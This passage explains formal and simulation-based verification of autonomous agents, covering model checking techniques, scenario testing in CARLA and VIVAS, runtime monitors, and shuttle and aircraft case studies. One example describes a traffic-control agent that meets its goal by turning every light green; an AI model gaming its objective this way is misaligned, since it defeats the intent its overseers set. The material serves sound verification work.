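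The method is risky when checking for timing faults, such as the deadlock that froze Deep Space One's software. If an engineer wrongly declares two actions independent when both use the same memory, the search may skip the one order in which they interfere.

Symmetry reduction merges states that differ only in which of several identical components is in which condition. Ten identical shuttles, each waiting, crossing or gone, have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states. If only the number of shuttles in each condition matters, 66 remain. The property being checked must also treat the shuttles alike. Checking that shuttle 3 eventually crosses requires tracking that shuttle separately, which raises the count to 165.

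Components that look identical may behave differently. If the software settles ties in favour of the lower number, shuttle 10 might wait for ever while the others cross, and a model that treats all ten as interchangeable could miss this. Finding duplicate states can also take a lot of computation. Counting works when any shuttle can swap places with any other, but with more complicated arrangements the program has to pick one standard representative from each group of equivalent states, a task that *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017) describes as NP-hard. Counting also becomes impractical when each component is complex, a problem that *Efficient Symmetry Reduction and the Use of State Symmetries for Symbolic Model* (2010) calls local state-space explosion. For example, an agent with ten yes/no beliefs has 1,024 possible states, and the model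 would need a counter for each.

### Searching sets of states at once

A model checker can describe whole sets of states with logical formulas instead of visiting each state individually. This technique, called symbolic model checking, has no special connection with symbolic AI.

A model checker can store such a set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that branches on one yes/no value at a time and merges branches that continue identically. For example, the set of all combinations of 40 inputs in which an even number are true has about 550 billion members, but its diagram needs only 79 decision points, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. The model checker computes the diagram of all states reachable in one more step directly from the diagram of those it has already reached, and stops when no new states appear.

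The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order in which it tests its variables. Checking whether two 20-bit numbers are equal takes a diagram with 60 decision points if corresponding bits are tested in pairs, but more than three million if all the bits of the first number are tested before those of the second. Some operations, such as multiplication, produce huge diagrams in every order. A poor order may make the check run out of memory before reaching a verdict, but it does not make the verdict wrong.

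Bounded model checking hands the search to a SAT solver. The engineer chooses a number of steps k and writes a single formula, which is true exactly when the states s₀ to sₖ form a run that violates the property:

Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

Any solution is a counterexample. The formula grows only linearly with k, and the solver can rule out vast numbers of runs at once. Setting k = 1 is enough to find the run in which a person appears just as the shuttle sets off.

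If the formula has no solution, the model has no violation within k steps. A rover whose battery lasts 50 steps would pass any 20-step check for a flat battery. The result is a proof only if k steps are enough to reach every state. The shuttle can reach all 16 of its states within one step, so one step is enough to check any property of single states, and two steps cover all 128 transitions. For larger models, finding a sufficient k can be as hard as the original problem.

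Solvers are powerful, but their running time is hard to predict. Andrew Helwer, a software engineer who wrote a guide to building model checkers for the specification language TLA⁺, describes "performance cliffs", where a simple change to a formula turns a check that takes under a second into one that doesn't finish in time. Helwer also reports that people who verify computer processors find the idea of returning to state-by-state search laughable.

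### Splitting by assumption and guarantee

Two agents with 20 yes/no beliefs each have about a trillion joint states, but checking the agents separately involves only about two million. Checking the two search-and-rescue robots separately gave a smaller reduction. The basic rule is that if one agent meets requirement G whenever its partner behaves as A describes, and the partner always behaves that way, then the two together meet G.

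Engineers have to prove, or at least test, the partner's behaviour separately. The most tempting mistake is to have each proof assume what the other is meant to show. Suppose two shuttles meet at a narrow bridge and each waits for the other to go first. An engineer can prove that shuttle 1 eventually crosses if shuttle 2 does, and that shuttle 2 eventually crosses if shuttle 1 does. Both proofs are correct, but neither shuttle ever moves. For requirements that something bad never happens, circular reasoning can be sound if each proof relies only on the partner's behaviour up to the previous step, because the argument can then start at the first step and work forwards.

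### Checking only small instances

When a system can have any number of vehicles, messages or waypoints, engineers often check every instance up to some small size. Daniel Jackson, who designed the modelling language Alloy, named the idea behind this the small scope hypothesis. It is the idea that most errors have a counterexample with only a few objects, as a collision needs only two vehicles. Checking every arrangement of three vehicles may find more faults than running a few tests with thirty, because it includes odd combinations that nobody would think to test.

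Helwer gives the example of a distributed system, where going from three nodes to five can make the search impossibly large. This creates pressure to stop at three, but some errors appear only with four or more. For example, suppose every vehicle at a crossroads with no lights gives way to the one on its right. If four vehicles arrive, one on each road, they all wait forever, whereas with three or fewer, at least one has an empty road to its right and can go.

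Here an engineer can see that four is enough, because only the vehicle at the front of each road matters. For some families of systems, researchers have proved a similar cutoff, a size beyond which no new kind of error can appear. Without a cutoff, the hypothesis is a generalisation from experience. It is least reliable when the design contains a large fixed number. For example, a check with three messages will never find an overflow in a message queue with room for 100.

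### Proof instead of search

A single proof can cover systems of every size. Suppose a fleet of shuttles shares a single-lane bridge, and only the shuttle that holds an electronic token may enter. The claim to prove is that two shuttles are never on the bridge together. A proof by induction shows that a statement is true at the start and that no step can make it false. The claim by itself is too weak for induction, because if a shuttle were on the bridge without the token, the holder could join it. The proof needs the stronger statement that there is exactly one token and that any shuttle on the bridge holds it. Every step preserves this statement, because a shuttle needs the token to enter and may pass it on only when off the bridge. The argument doesn't depend on the number of shuttles, so it holds for a fleet of any size.

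Experts used to need years to find such strengthened statements and work through every kind of step for a large program. By Helwer's rough estimate, model checking gave perhaps 80 per cent of the confidence for 20 per cent of the effort.

In 2026, AI reduced the work needed to write proofs. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann had argued in *Prediction* (2025) that proofs suit language models especially well, because it does no harm if a model writes nonsense. A small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

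The largest demonstration so far came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned each test's expected outcome into the property that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many for any search to try one by one. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work covered 239 fuzz tests and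 took a few weeks.

The proofs total about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. It also reports that the attempt to prove the programs safe exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes for them.

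The guarantee holds only for a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. It therefore does not cover faults in the timing of parallel processes, the kind that stopped Deep Space One. Some targets also remained unproved. "Does not crash" is an unusually easy requirement to state, since the fuzz tests already contained it, whereas nobody has a ready-made test that defines when a shuttle should give way. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck shifts to writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions.

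Anything outside the proof can still fail. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that had been verified in Lean, another proof assistant. The fuzzing found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs alongside the verified program. Helwer also makes trust in the proof system a condition, and links to a post-mortem on a bug in a checker's core.

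Helwer's main question is what use state-by-state model checking still has, now that a company can pay for a decent chance of an automatic proof that nobody can read. One answer is that engineers understand it, since anyone who can program can follow a search through states, estimate its size and adjust the model. Helwer doubts this will be enough to keep the method in wide use.

That may underrate the value of a counterexample for a system such as the shuttle. When a prover fails, the claim may be false or the prover may not have found the proof, whereas a completed search either establishes the property or returns a run that violates it, which an engineer can examine. Requirements for a symbolic agent often change several times before people agree on them. Since a model of a few thousand states takes seconds to search, making proofs easier would save little effort at that stage.

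Helwer also sees uses that connect the model to the running program. In model-based testing, the model generates test cases that steer the real system through its states. In trace validation, engineers record what the real system does, often under deliberately difficult conditions, and check whether the model permits each step. Both are laborious because almost nobody designs software to be tested this way. Helwer names the databases FoundationDB and TigerBeetle as the exceptions. A BDI agent may be easier to adapt than most programs, because its reasoning already proceeds in separate steps and a log can record its beliefs at each one.

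## Choosing scenarios and running them in simulation

In the shuttle's model, a person is either ahead or not, and the shuttle always stops within one step. A simulator adds distances, speeds, brakes and sensors. But each simulation follows only one course of events and can take several minutes, so engineers have to choose which ones to run.

### The parts of a scenario

A test scenario has a starting situation, events, parameters and a monitor that gives the verdict. For the shuttle, these might be:

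- Starting situation: the shuttle is 40 metres from the junction and approaches a green light at 5 metres per second, while a pedestrian waits on the kerb.
- Event: the pedestrian steps into the road when the shuttle comes within a certain distance.
- Parameters: that distance (5 to 30 metres), the pedestrian's walking speed and the thickness of the fog.
- Monitor: a program that reads the recorded run and checks whether the shuttle stopped in time.

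*Simulation-Based Testing, Validation, and Training with Probabilistic Programming* (Kim, 2023) calls a scenario abstract if its parameters have ranges or probability distributions, and concrete if each parameter has a single value. A simulator can run only concrete scenarios. Kim writes abstract scenarios in Scenic, a programming language built for this purpose. In one example, a car stands half a metre from the kerb, turned 10 to 20 degrees from the direction of traffic and less than 20 metres from the car under test. Scenic draws random values that meet these conditions, so a program of about twenty lines can generate any number of different scenes.

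Other road users react to the vehicle under test, so engineers can't write out every event in advance. Scenic instead gives each road user a behaviour, a rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. At every time step, the Scenic program sets the actions, and the simulator computes their effects and returns the new state.

### From a property to a verdict

An agent's own report of success cannot replace a monitor, because an agent can achieve its goal while behaving wrongly. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) gives the example of a traffic-control agent that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green. An agent may also behave correctly and still fail to route cars to their destination because an accident has blocked the only bridge.

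A monitor is a small machine, built from a temporal formula, that reads a recorded run one state at a time. For P2, which requires the shuttle to be stopped one step after a person is seen, it only has to store whether a person was ahead at the previous step. If so, and the shuttle is moving now, the run violates P2. After each state, the monitor's verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the property, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "undecided" if the outcome depends on later states.

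The table shows the verdicts for a run in which a person steps out in front of the moving shuttle. P1 requires that the shuttle never move while a person is ahead of it.

| Step | Person ahead | Shuttle | P1 | P2 | The shuttle moves at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | stopped | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 1 | no | moving | undecided | undecided | true |
| 2 | yes | moving | false | undecided | true |
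| 3 | yes | stopped | false | undecided | true |
| 4 | no | stopped | false | undecided | true |

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) points out that a monitor for "eventually" can stop as soon as the good state occurs, and a monitor for "never" can stop as soon as the bad state occurs. The shuttle did what P2 requires, but the verdict on P2 stays undecided because the shuttle might fail to stop for the next person. A longer recording could not confirm P2 either. A finite run can refute an "always" property, but *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) notes that confirming one would take the whole infinite run. The monitor for "always a" in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) therefore has no state for the verdict "true".

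For some properties, a monitor can never reach a verdict. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) call a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would settle whether it holds. P3, which requires the shuttle to keep moving if the way keeps opening, is not monitorable. After any recording, the way might stay closed for ever, which satisfies P3, or stay open for ever while the shuttle stands still, which violates it. A tester can replace P3 with a version that has a deadline, for example that the shuttle never stands still for 20 steps in a row while the way is open.

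Some runs have a natural end, such as when the shuttle completes a delivery and parks. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) treats such a run as complete, so the monitor can give a final verdict of "true" on an "always" property. That verdict applies only to that delivery. If the simulation ended only because of a time limit, the engineers should treat the recording as the beginning of a longer run.

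Simulation also lets a monitor compare the agent's beliefs with the facts, because the simulator holds the true position of every object. If the shuttle's sensor misses a pedestrian in fog, the agent may act correctly on its beliefs while the monitor reports that the shuttle kept moving towards the pedestrian.

### Lists, random draws and pairs

Experts can list situations they know are dangerous. Kim used seven scenarios from a list of typical pre-crash situations by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Such lists focus testing on known dangers, but they may omit situations that expose faults specific to the software. For example, the shuttle's original rules had no command for an empty road with a green light, and an expert on human drivers would probably not think to test whether it sets off in that situation.

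Random sampling draws each parameter from a probability distribution. If the distribution matches real operation, the share of runs that fail is an estimate of the real failure rate, which none of the other methods provides directly. But most runs are uneventful, and rare combinations may never come up.

Another approach is to ensure that certain combinations come up. Suppose a scenario has ten factors, such as the weather and the type of vehicle ahead, each with four possible values, giving 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If a fault needs only two particular values to coincide, such as fog and a stationary lorry, covering every pair of values is enough. Any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, and each test covers one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 16 tests.

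With ten factors, 16 tests are not enough. They would have to cover each pair of values exactly once, so no two tests could agree on two factors. But each test would agree with three others on each factor, making 30 agreements with only 15 other tests. A simple construction uses 28 tests. The first 16 cover all pairs for five factors, and the other five factors copy the values of the first five. The only pairs still missing are those in which a factor and its copy differ, and 12 more tests cover these.

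Covering pairs can miss faults that need three values. Any three of the ten factors have 64 combinations of values, of which 28 tests cover at most 28. The shuttle's original rules show how much can depend on luck. Four tests are enough to cover all pairs of its three yes/no inputs, and there are two ways to choose them:

| Test set | Inputs that are "yes" in each test | Faults found in the original rules |
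|---|---|---|
| A | none; red and officer; red and person; officer and person | the gap and two of the three conflicts |
| B | red; officer; person; all three | one of the three conflicts |

Set B misses the gap because it occurs only when all three inputs are "no".

### Searching for failures

A search for failures uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. The monitor often returns a number as well as a verdict, such as the smallest distance between the shuttle and the pedestrian. The search can use this number to move from safe runs towards near misses and then to collisions.

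Such a search has to balance exploring new situations against returning to those that have already caused trouble. Kim adapted a method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The program divides each parameter's range into buckets and gives each bucket the score

observed reward + √(2 ln t / T)

where t is the number of runs so far and T is the number that used this bucket. The reward reflects how often the bucket has led to the worst violations found. The second term favours neglected buckets. After 100 runs, it adds 0.43 to the score of a bucket used 50 times and 2.15 to that of a bucket used twice. For each parameter, the program picks the bucket with the highest score and draws a random value from it.

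Kim compared the slot-machine method with two others on the seven NHTSA scenarios, running each for 30 minutes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A run counted as a failure if the centre of another vehicle came within 5 metres of the centre of the car under test. One of the other methods concentrates on regions where it has already found failures. It found the most failures, but they were clustered in a small part of the space. The other spreads its tests evenly, whatever the results, and found the fewest. The slot-machine method came between them in both the number and variety of failures.

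In other tests, the same tools exposed faults in Apollo, an open-source driving system. It sometimes got stuck at stop signs or stopped far beyond the line at a junction.

A list of failures is more useful if engineers can see what the failures have in common. Kim and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center tested a neural network that detects cars in images. They fed the parameters of each simulated scene, and whether the network had detected the cars correctly, to programs that learn readable rules, including decision trees. When they used the rules for failure to narrow the scenarios, the share of images with wrong detections rose from 34.7 to 87.2 per cent, so the rules had captured much of what made those scenes difficult.

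### Generating scenarios from a symbolic model

VIVAS, a framework developed in a project funded by the European Space Agency, uses a model checker to write the scenarios. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025), in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, apply it to motorway driving in CARLA. The process has four steps:

1. Engineers write a simplified symbolic model of the traffic and define the situations they want to cover.
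2. For each situation, the program gives the model checker the property that this situation never occurs. A counterexample is a run in which it does.
3. The program turns the counterexample into one or more concrete scenarios by filling in details such as positions and weather.
4. The simulator runs them, and a monitor checks both whether the car met its requirements and whether the planned situation actually occurred.

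The model has three lanes, with the car under test in the middle one and two other cars free to accelerate, brake and change lanes. Time advances in steps of one second. The coverage criterion uses a grid of three by three cells centred on the car under test. Each scenario specifies a cell for each of the other cars at one moment, and another for each at a later moment. The property for the model checker is

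¬F (car 1 in A₁ ∧ car 2 in A₂ ∧ X F (car 1 in B₁ ∧ car 2 in B₂))

With eight cells around the car, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 such scenarios. Goyal and colleagues selected 144, using the symmetry between the two other cars to leave out similar cases. The model checker produced 142 of them within its limit of 1,000 seconds each, and the other two with a limit of 1,300 seconds.

The researchers ran each scenario in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions, with the other cars 4 metres behind the car under test, level with it, or 4 metres ahead. The 144 scenarios and 12 combinations of weather and position made 1,728 runs for each of four driving agents. At 5 to 10 minutes per run, testing one agent takes 6 to 12 days on a single machine. All four agents use machine learning for perception and planning, with conventional controllers below, so they are not symbolic AI. Only the model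 that generates the tests is symbolic. The same procedure would work for a symbolic driver, because VIVAS treats the system under test as a black box.

The monitor checked that the car eventually travelled 200 metres to its goal and never hit a car in front. A limit of 100 simulated seconds meant that the car in effect had to reach its goal within that time.

| Agent | Situations reached at least once (of 144) | Runs that reached their planned situation (of 1,728) | Runs with a crash | Crashes in runs that reached their planned situation | Runs that missed the goal |
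|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 90 | 816 | 253 | 81 | 229 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 86 | 610 | 228 | 85 | 230 |
| TCP | 64 | 235 | 19 | 1 | 1,020 |
| LAV | 35 | 231 | 222 | 18 | 743 |

TCP's low number of crashes is misleading. It braked to a standstill whenever another vehicle approached in the next lane, and it missed its goal in well over half the runs. (The published total is 1,020, but the counts for the separate conditions add up to 1,071.)

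Coverage was complete in the symbolic model but reached at most 90 of the 144 situations in CARLA. The other cars followed movements planned around an agent driving at constant speed, but the real agents' speeds varied by up to 1 metre per second, so the other cars often missed their cells. Vehicles in CARLA could also accelerate at up to 12 metres per second squared, more than twice the model's limit of 5.6. VIVAS counts a run towards coverage only if the planned situation occurs. Most of Interfuser's crashes happened in runs that had deviated from the plan. These are still crashes, but they may also indicate that the symbolic model needs revision.

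The starting positions mattered more than the weather. Of Interfuser's 253 crashes, 160 happened when the other cars began 4 metres behind, because they then cut in more closely. The same was true of 195 of TF++ WP Ensemble's 228 crashes. Testing a situation once is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle it. In one scenario, Interfuser crashed when a car cut in from the right at night in the rain, and it was still accelerating after the car had entered its lane. It did not crash in the same scenario in the other three kinds of weather.

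### Counting paths through an agent's program

Coverage can also refer to the program under test. Winikoff and Cranefield counted the paths through BDI programs. In their model, each goal has several plans, and each plan consists of actions and further goals. A path is one complete sequence of plan choices and action successes or failures.

Most BDI languages try another plan when one fails, which greatly increases the number of ways a goal can succeed. Suppose a goal has two plans, a and b, each with a single action. Without retries, the goal can succeed in two ways. With retries, it can succeed in four: a succeeds, b succeeds, a fails and then b succeeds, or b fails and then a succeeds. In general, if each plan can succeed in S ways and fail in F ways, the goal can succeed in 2S + 2FS ways.

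The product FS grows rapidly as goals nest inside plans. The smallest program in the comparison has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. Without retries, it has 128 successful paths. With retries, each plan for its top goal can succeed in 1,048,576 ways (S) and fail in 3,019,651 (F), which gives the program 6,332,669,231,104 successful paths. About 18 trillion more paths end in failure. A conventional program of the same size, without loops, has at most about 7 billion paths.

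These programs are artificially regular, so Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a workflow with 57 goals from the car maker Daimler. It had 294,912 successful paths without retries. Allowing retries raised this to between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰, depending on whether each plan contains one action or as many as four.

Far fewer tests are needed if they only have to cover every branch, meaning that each choice in the program goes each possible way at least once. Winikoff (2017) calculated in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* that 141 tests are enough for the smallest program. An earlier analysis, *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016), had put the number at 78. Switching off retries barely changes the number of tests needed for branch coverage.

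| Goals | Actions | Successful paths without retries | Successful paths with retries | Tests to cover every branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 62 | 128 | 6.3 × 10¹² | 141 |
| 91 | 363 | 1,594,323 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 |
| 259 | 776 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 |
| 157 | 627 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 10,777 |

Winikoff stresses that branch coverage is a minimum, because an agent's behaviour often depends on its history. Suppose a robot's first plan for lifting a box fails and leaves the gripper closed, while the second plan works only if the gripper is open. In one test, the first plan might fail and the robot might then try a third plan. In another, the robot might start with the second plan and succeed. Together the tests cover those branches but never try the second plan after the first has failed.

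The shuttle is much easier to test. A run of 20 steps has 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible sequences of inputs. But each command depends only on the current inputs, so four tests cover every branch of the shuttle's repaired rules and eight cover every situation.

Retries also make failures rare, which is good for users but makes the failures harder to find by random testing. In the program with 91 goals, if each action fails 5 per cent of the time, the top goal fails in 72 per cent of runs without retries but in only 0.81 per cent with them. If each action fails 1 per cent of the time, retries cut the figure from 22 per cent to 0.006 per cent. In simulation, engineers can make chosen actions fail instead of waiting for a run in which the top goal fails by chance.

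### How many random runs are enough

The system has too many paths to test one by one, but engineers can still estimate how often it fails by testing a random sample. The sample size they need depends on the precision they want, and is the same for a program with eight paths as for one with trillions.

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, engineers need enough clean runs to make this probability at most 0.05:

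n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this gives 2,995 runs. If the system's failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, 2,995 runs without a failure would occur at most one time in 20. Since n is approximately 3/p, showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. If any of the 2,995 runs fails, they no longer support the 1 in 1,000 limit with 95% confidence. A test planned to allow for one failure needs about 4,740 runs. At CARLA's 5 to 10 minutes per run, 2,995 runs would take 10 to 21 days on one machine.

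Estimating a failure rate, as opposed to showing that it is low, takes a different formula. Hoeffding's bound limits the probability that the observed rate differs from the true one by ε or more:

P(|observed rate − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln 40 / (2ε²). For ε = 0.01, this is 18,445 runs, and halving the margin to 0.005 takes four times as many. The bound is valid for any true rate, so it often requires more runs than necessary. A margin of 0.01 is also too coarse to distinguish a rare failure rate, such as 1 in 1,000, from zero.

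These formulas assume independent runs drawn from the conditions that the system will meet in operation. Several common practices break these assumptions:

- Repeating the same scenario in a simulator with no randomness gives the same result each time, so 2,995 repetitions are worth one run.
- Related scenarios tend to succeed or fail together. If 1,728 independent random runs had no failures, the 95 per cent limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 577. If they were 144 random scenarios with 12 variants each, and the variants always agreed, the limit would be only about 1 in 49.
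- Expert lists, pair coverage and VIVAS choose scenarios deliberately, and a search for failures steers towards trouble. The share of failures among such runs is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.
- Fixing the software after a failure starts the count again, because the earlier runs tested a different program.

The observed failure rate also depends on the mix of conditions tested. Suppose an agent fails in 10 per cent of runs in night rain and never otherwise. If night rain makes up 25 per cent of the tests but 5 per cent of real driving, the observed failure rate is 2.5 per cent and the true rate is 0.5 per cent. If engineers know how common each condition is in real driving, they can correct for this by weighting the results accordingly.

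Running more simulations does not help when the simulator makes the same error every time. Goyal and colleagues note that rain in CARLA affects only the cameras, not how the vehicles move. An agent could pass any number of simulated runs in heavy rain without having to brake on a slippery road.

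## Using simulation and model checking to correct each other

Engineers can use a simulator to find mistakes in a formal model, and a model checker to find faults that simulation has missed, provided that the same agent program runs in both. The work goes round in a loop:

1. Model-check the agent against an environment model and a list of properties.
2. Run the same agent in a simulator, with monitors for the same properties.
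3. Compare the verdicts, along with any measurements that both can supply, such as stopping times.
4. Where they differ, find out why, and revise the environment model, the agent's rules, the property or the simulator.
5. Start again, because a revision can invalidate earlier results.

Sometimes a simulated run violates a property that the model checker has proved. Either the run contains something that the model leaves out, such as slow brakes, or the model checker's formula and the simulation's monitor express different requirements. Nobody should rely on the proof until the engineers know which explanation is correct.

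In other cases the model checker returns a counterexample that never appears in simulation. The engineers should start the simulator in the counterexample's starting state and replay the same events. If the agent fails, the fault is real and the earlier simulations did not cover that case. If the simulator cannot produce the events at all, the environment model may be too permissive. The engineers can forbid those events in the model, but only if they are also impossible in the real world. For example, real pedestrians may turn back even if the simulated ones never do.

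Agreement between the model and the simulator can also mislead. If both represent the shuttle's sensor as perfect, their results for foggy days will match but be wrong.

### The shuttle's brakes

The shuttle's model allows it to stop within one step, and on that basis the model checker proved P2, which requires the shuttle to be stopped one step after a person is seen. Now let each step last one second, and put the shuttle in a simulator where it travels at 5 metres per second, takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared:

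- time to stop: 0.5 + 5/3 ≈ 2.17 seconds
- distance to stop: 5 × 0.5 + 5²/(2 × 3) ≈ 6.7 metres

| Seconds after the person appears | Speed (m/s) | Distance covered (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.7 |

The simulated shuttle violates P2 whenever a person appears while it is at full speed. Its rules give the right command each time. The mistake is in the model, where "stop" takes effect within a single step. An engineer could make P2 hold by making each step three seconds long, but the modelled shuttle would then check the road only once every three seconds.

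A better model has four speeds: full speed, slowing, nearly stopped and stopped. The command "stop" moves the shuttle one place along this list, and "go" returns it to full speed. The real shuttle cannot accelerate that fast, but the simplification errs on the safe side because stopping takes longest from full speed. With three yes/no inputs, the model has 4 × 8 = 32 states. The revised property is that the shuttle stops within three steps of seeing a person:

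G (person → (X ¬moving ∨ X X ¬moving ∨ X X X ¬moving))

This fails too. In the counterexample, the light is green throughout and no officer is present.

| Step | Person ahead | Shuttle | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | full speed | stop |
| 1 | no | slowing | go |
| 2 | no | full speed | go |
| 3 | no | full speed | go |

The person steps back, and the rules cancel the braking because they depend only on the current inputs. Nobody is in danger in this run, but the model also contains a loop in which the person moves out and back at alternate steps and the shuttle never stops.

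There are two possible repairs. One is to commit to a full stop, with a new rule at the top of the list: once the shuttle has begun to brake, it brakes until it is at rest. The revised property then holds in all 32 states. The price is some unnecessary stops, for instance when a red light turns green a second after the shuttle begins to brake. The other repair leaves the rules alone and restricts the property to people who stay ahead:

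G ((person ∧ X person ∧ X X person) → X X X ¬moving)

The existing rules satisfy this formula. It excuses the harmless run in the table, but it also excuses the loop.

The simulator can show how much that matters. Suppose a person 9 metres ahead steps out, steps back after one second and steps out again a second later. By the time the person steps back, the shuttle has covered 4.6 metres and slowed to 3.5 metres per second. Even if it holds that speed rather than speeding up, it is 0.9 metres from the person when they reappear, and it will cover 1.75 metres before the brakes respond. A shuttle committed to stopping would have stopped 2.3 metres short of the person. The weaker property is therefore adequate only where people don't hesitate at the kerb, which is hard to guarantee.

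After choosing the new rule, the engineers have to recheck the other properties. P3, which requires the shuttle to keep moving if the way keeps opening, still holds, because the rule no longer applies once the shuttle is at rest.

### An aircraft in a model and in a flight simulator

Webster and colleagues followed this cycle with the unmanned aircraft that they checked against the Rules of the Air. They ran its agent, the Executive, both in Agent Java PathFinder and in a flight simulator that used FLIGHTLAB to compute flight dynamics in detail. The Executive received simulated sensor readings and sent back commands, such as a new heading. A simulated flight control system turned these commands into movements of the aircraft's controls.

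The study lists 23 properties. Some translate the Rules of the Air, and most of the others come from interviews with experts about airmanship, the things a competent pilot does without a written rule, such as checking the fuel before taxiing and changing route when airspace closes. One property requires the Executive to stop pursuing its mission once the mission is complete, which nobody would need to tell a human pilot.

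For most of the properties, the researchers used a simple environment model containing only the messages that the aircraft's seven subsystems might send. This model represented an intruder aircraft only as a sensor alert, with no position or speed. Such a model cannot express the rule against flying within 500 feet of another aircraft, so they built a more detailed one with headings, speeds, latitudes and longitudes. In it, an intruder flies straight at the unmanned aircraft at the same altitude. When the sensor detects the intruder, the Executive orders a turn to the right, and once the intruder is out of range, the aircraft turns back towards its route. For this check, the researchers reduced the Executive to the plans it needs to avoid a collision.

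The model checker proved the property G ¬B separation-unsafe for every sensor range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. The Executive gains the belief "separation-unsafe" exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet.

The researchers then compared the closest approach in the model with the closest approach in the flight simulator, using a sensor range of 20,000 feet:

| Version | Closest approach (feet) | Difference from the simulator (feet) |
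|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 820 | – |
| Detailed model, instant turns | 1,129 | 309 |
| Detailed model, gradual turns | 929 | 109 |

In the original model, the aircraft changed heading instantly, so it got out of the way too fast. In the simulator, it turned at 0.83 degrees per second. When the model used that turn rate, the difference shrank to 109 feet, and the property still held at every sensor range. Webster and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference may come from the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which they did not model.

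Both versions of the model overstate the separation, which is dangerous because they could show a safe distance when the aircraft is too close. The error does not change the result here, since even the simulated aircraft stayed 320 feet outside the limit. But the published comparison covers only the longest sensor range. At shorter ranges, the aircraft has less time to turn, and the proof relies on the model alone.

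Model checking also found an error that the simulated flights had missed. One property requires the Executive eventually to delete any belief about its fuel level, because keeping an old figure alongside a new one could lead it to approve a route without enough fuel. The check failed after 28 states and 5 minutes 41 seconds. A detailed log from a second run showed the aircraft parked at its destination, Sumburgh Airport, with the Executive still believing that it had 200 litres. The Executive received fuel readings at three points in the mission and deleted all but the first, which it received when the aircraft was preparing to taxi. The researchers added the missing deletion to one plan, and the check then passed after 365 states and 1 hour 59 minutes.

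The simulated flights had not revealed the error because the aircraft always carried enough fuel, so a wrong figure never changed a decision. A flight that reached Sumburgh with too little fuel to land might have exposed it. Counterexamples can suggest new scenarios to simulate in this way.

A more detailed environment model can leave some plans unchecked. The simple model lets the intruder alert be on or off at any time, so the check covers every decision that depends on the alert. In a detailed model, an intruder that never comes within range never triggers the alert, so the plans that respond to it never run. Webster and colleagues recommend using several environment models with different levels of detail.

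### Adding probabilities

The properties so far are either true or false of a model, but engineers often need to know how likely a failure is. Probabilistic model checking computes this probability directly. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes the main kinds of model it uses and two mature tools, PRISM and Storm.

The simplest kind of model is a discrete-time Markov chain, in which every transition has a probability and the probabilities out of each state add up to 1. To find the probability of eventually reaching a goal, the checker solves one equation for each state s:

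x(s) = Σ P(s, t) · x(t)

Here P(s, t) is the probability of moving from s to t, and the sum runs over all states t. The value x is 1 at the goal and 0 in any state from which the goal cannot be reached. Suppose at each step a drone finds the object it is looking for with probability 0.2, runs out of battery with probability 0.05, and otherwise keeps searching. Its chance of success satisfies x = 0.2 + 0.75x, so x = 0.8.

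When engineers don't have a probability for every choice, they can use a Markov decision process, which leaves some choices open, such as what an opponent will do. The checker then returns the highest and lowest probabilities those choices can produce.

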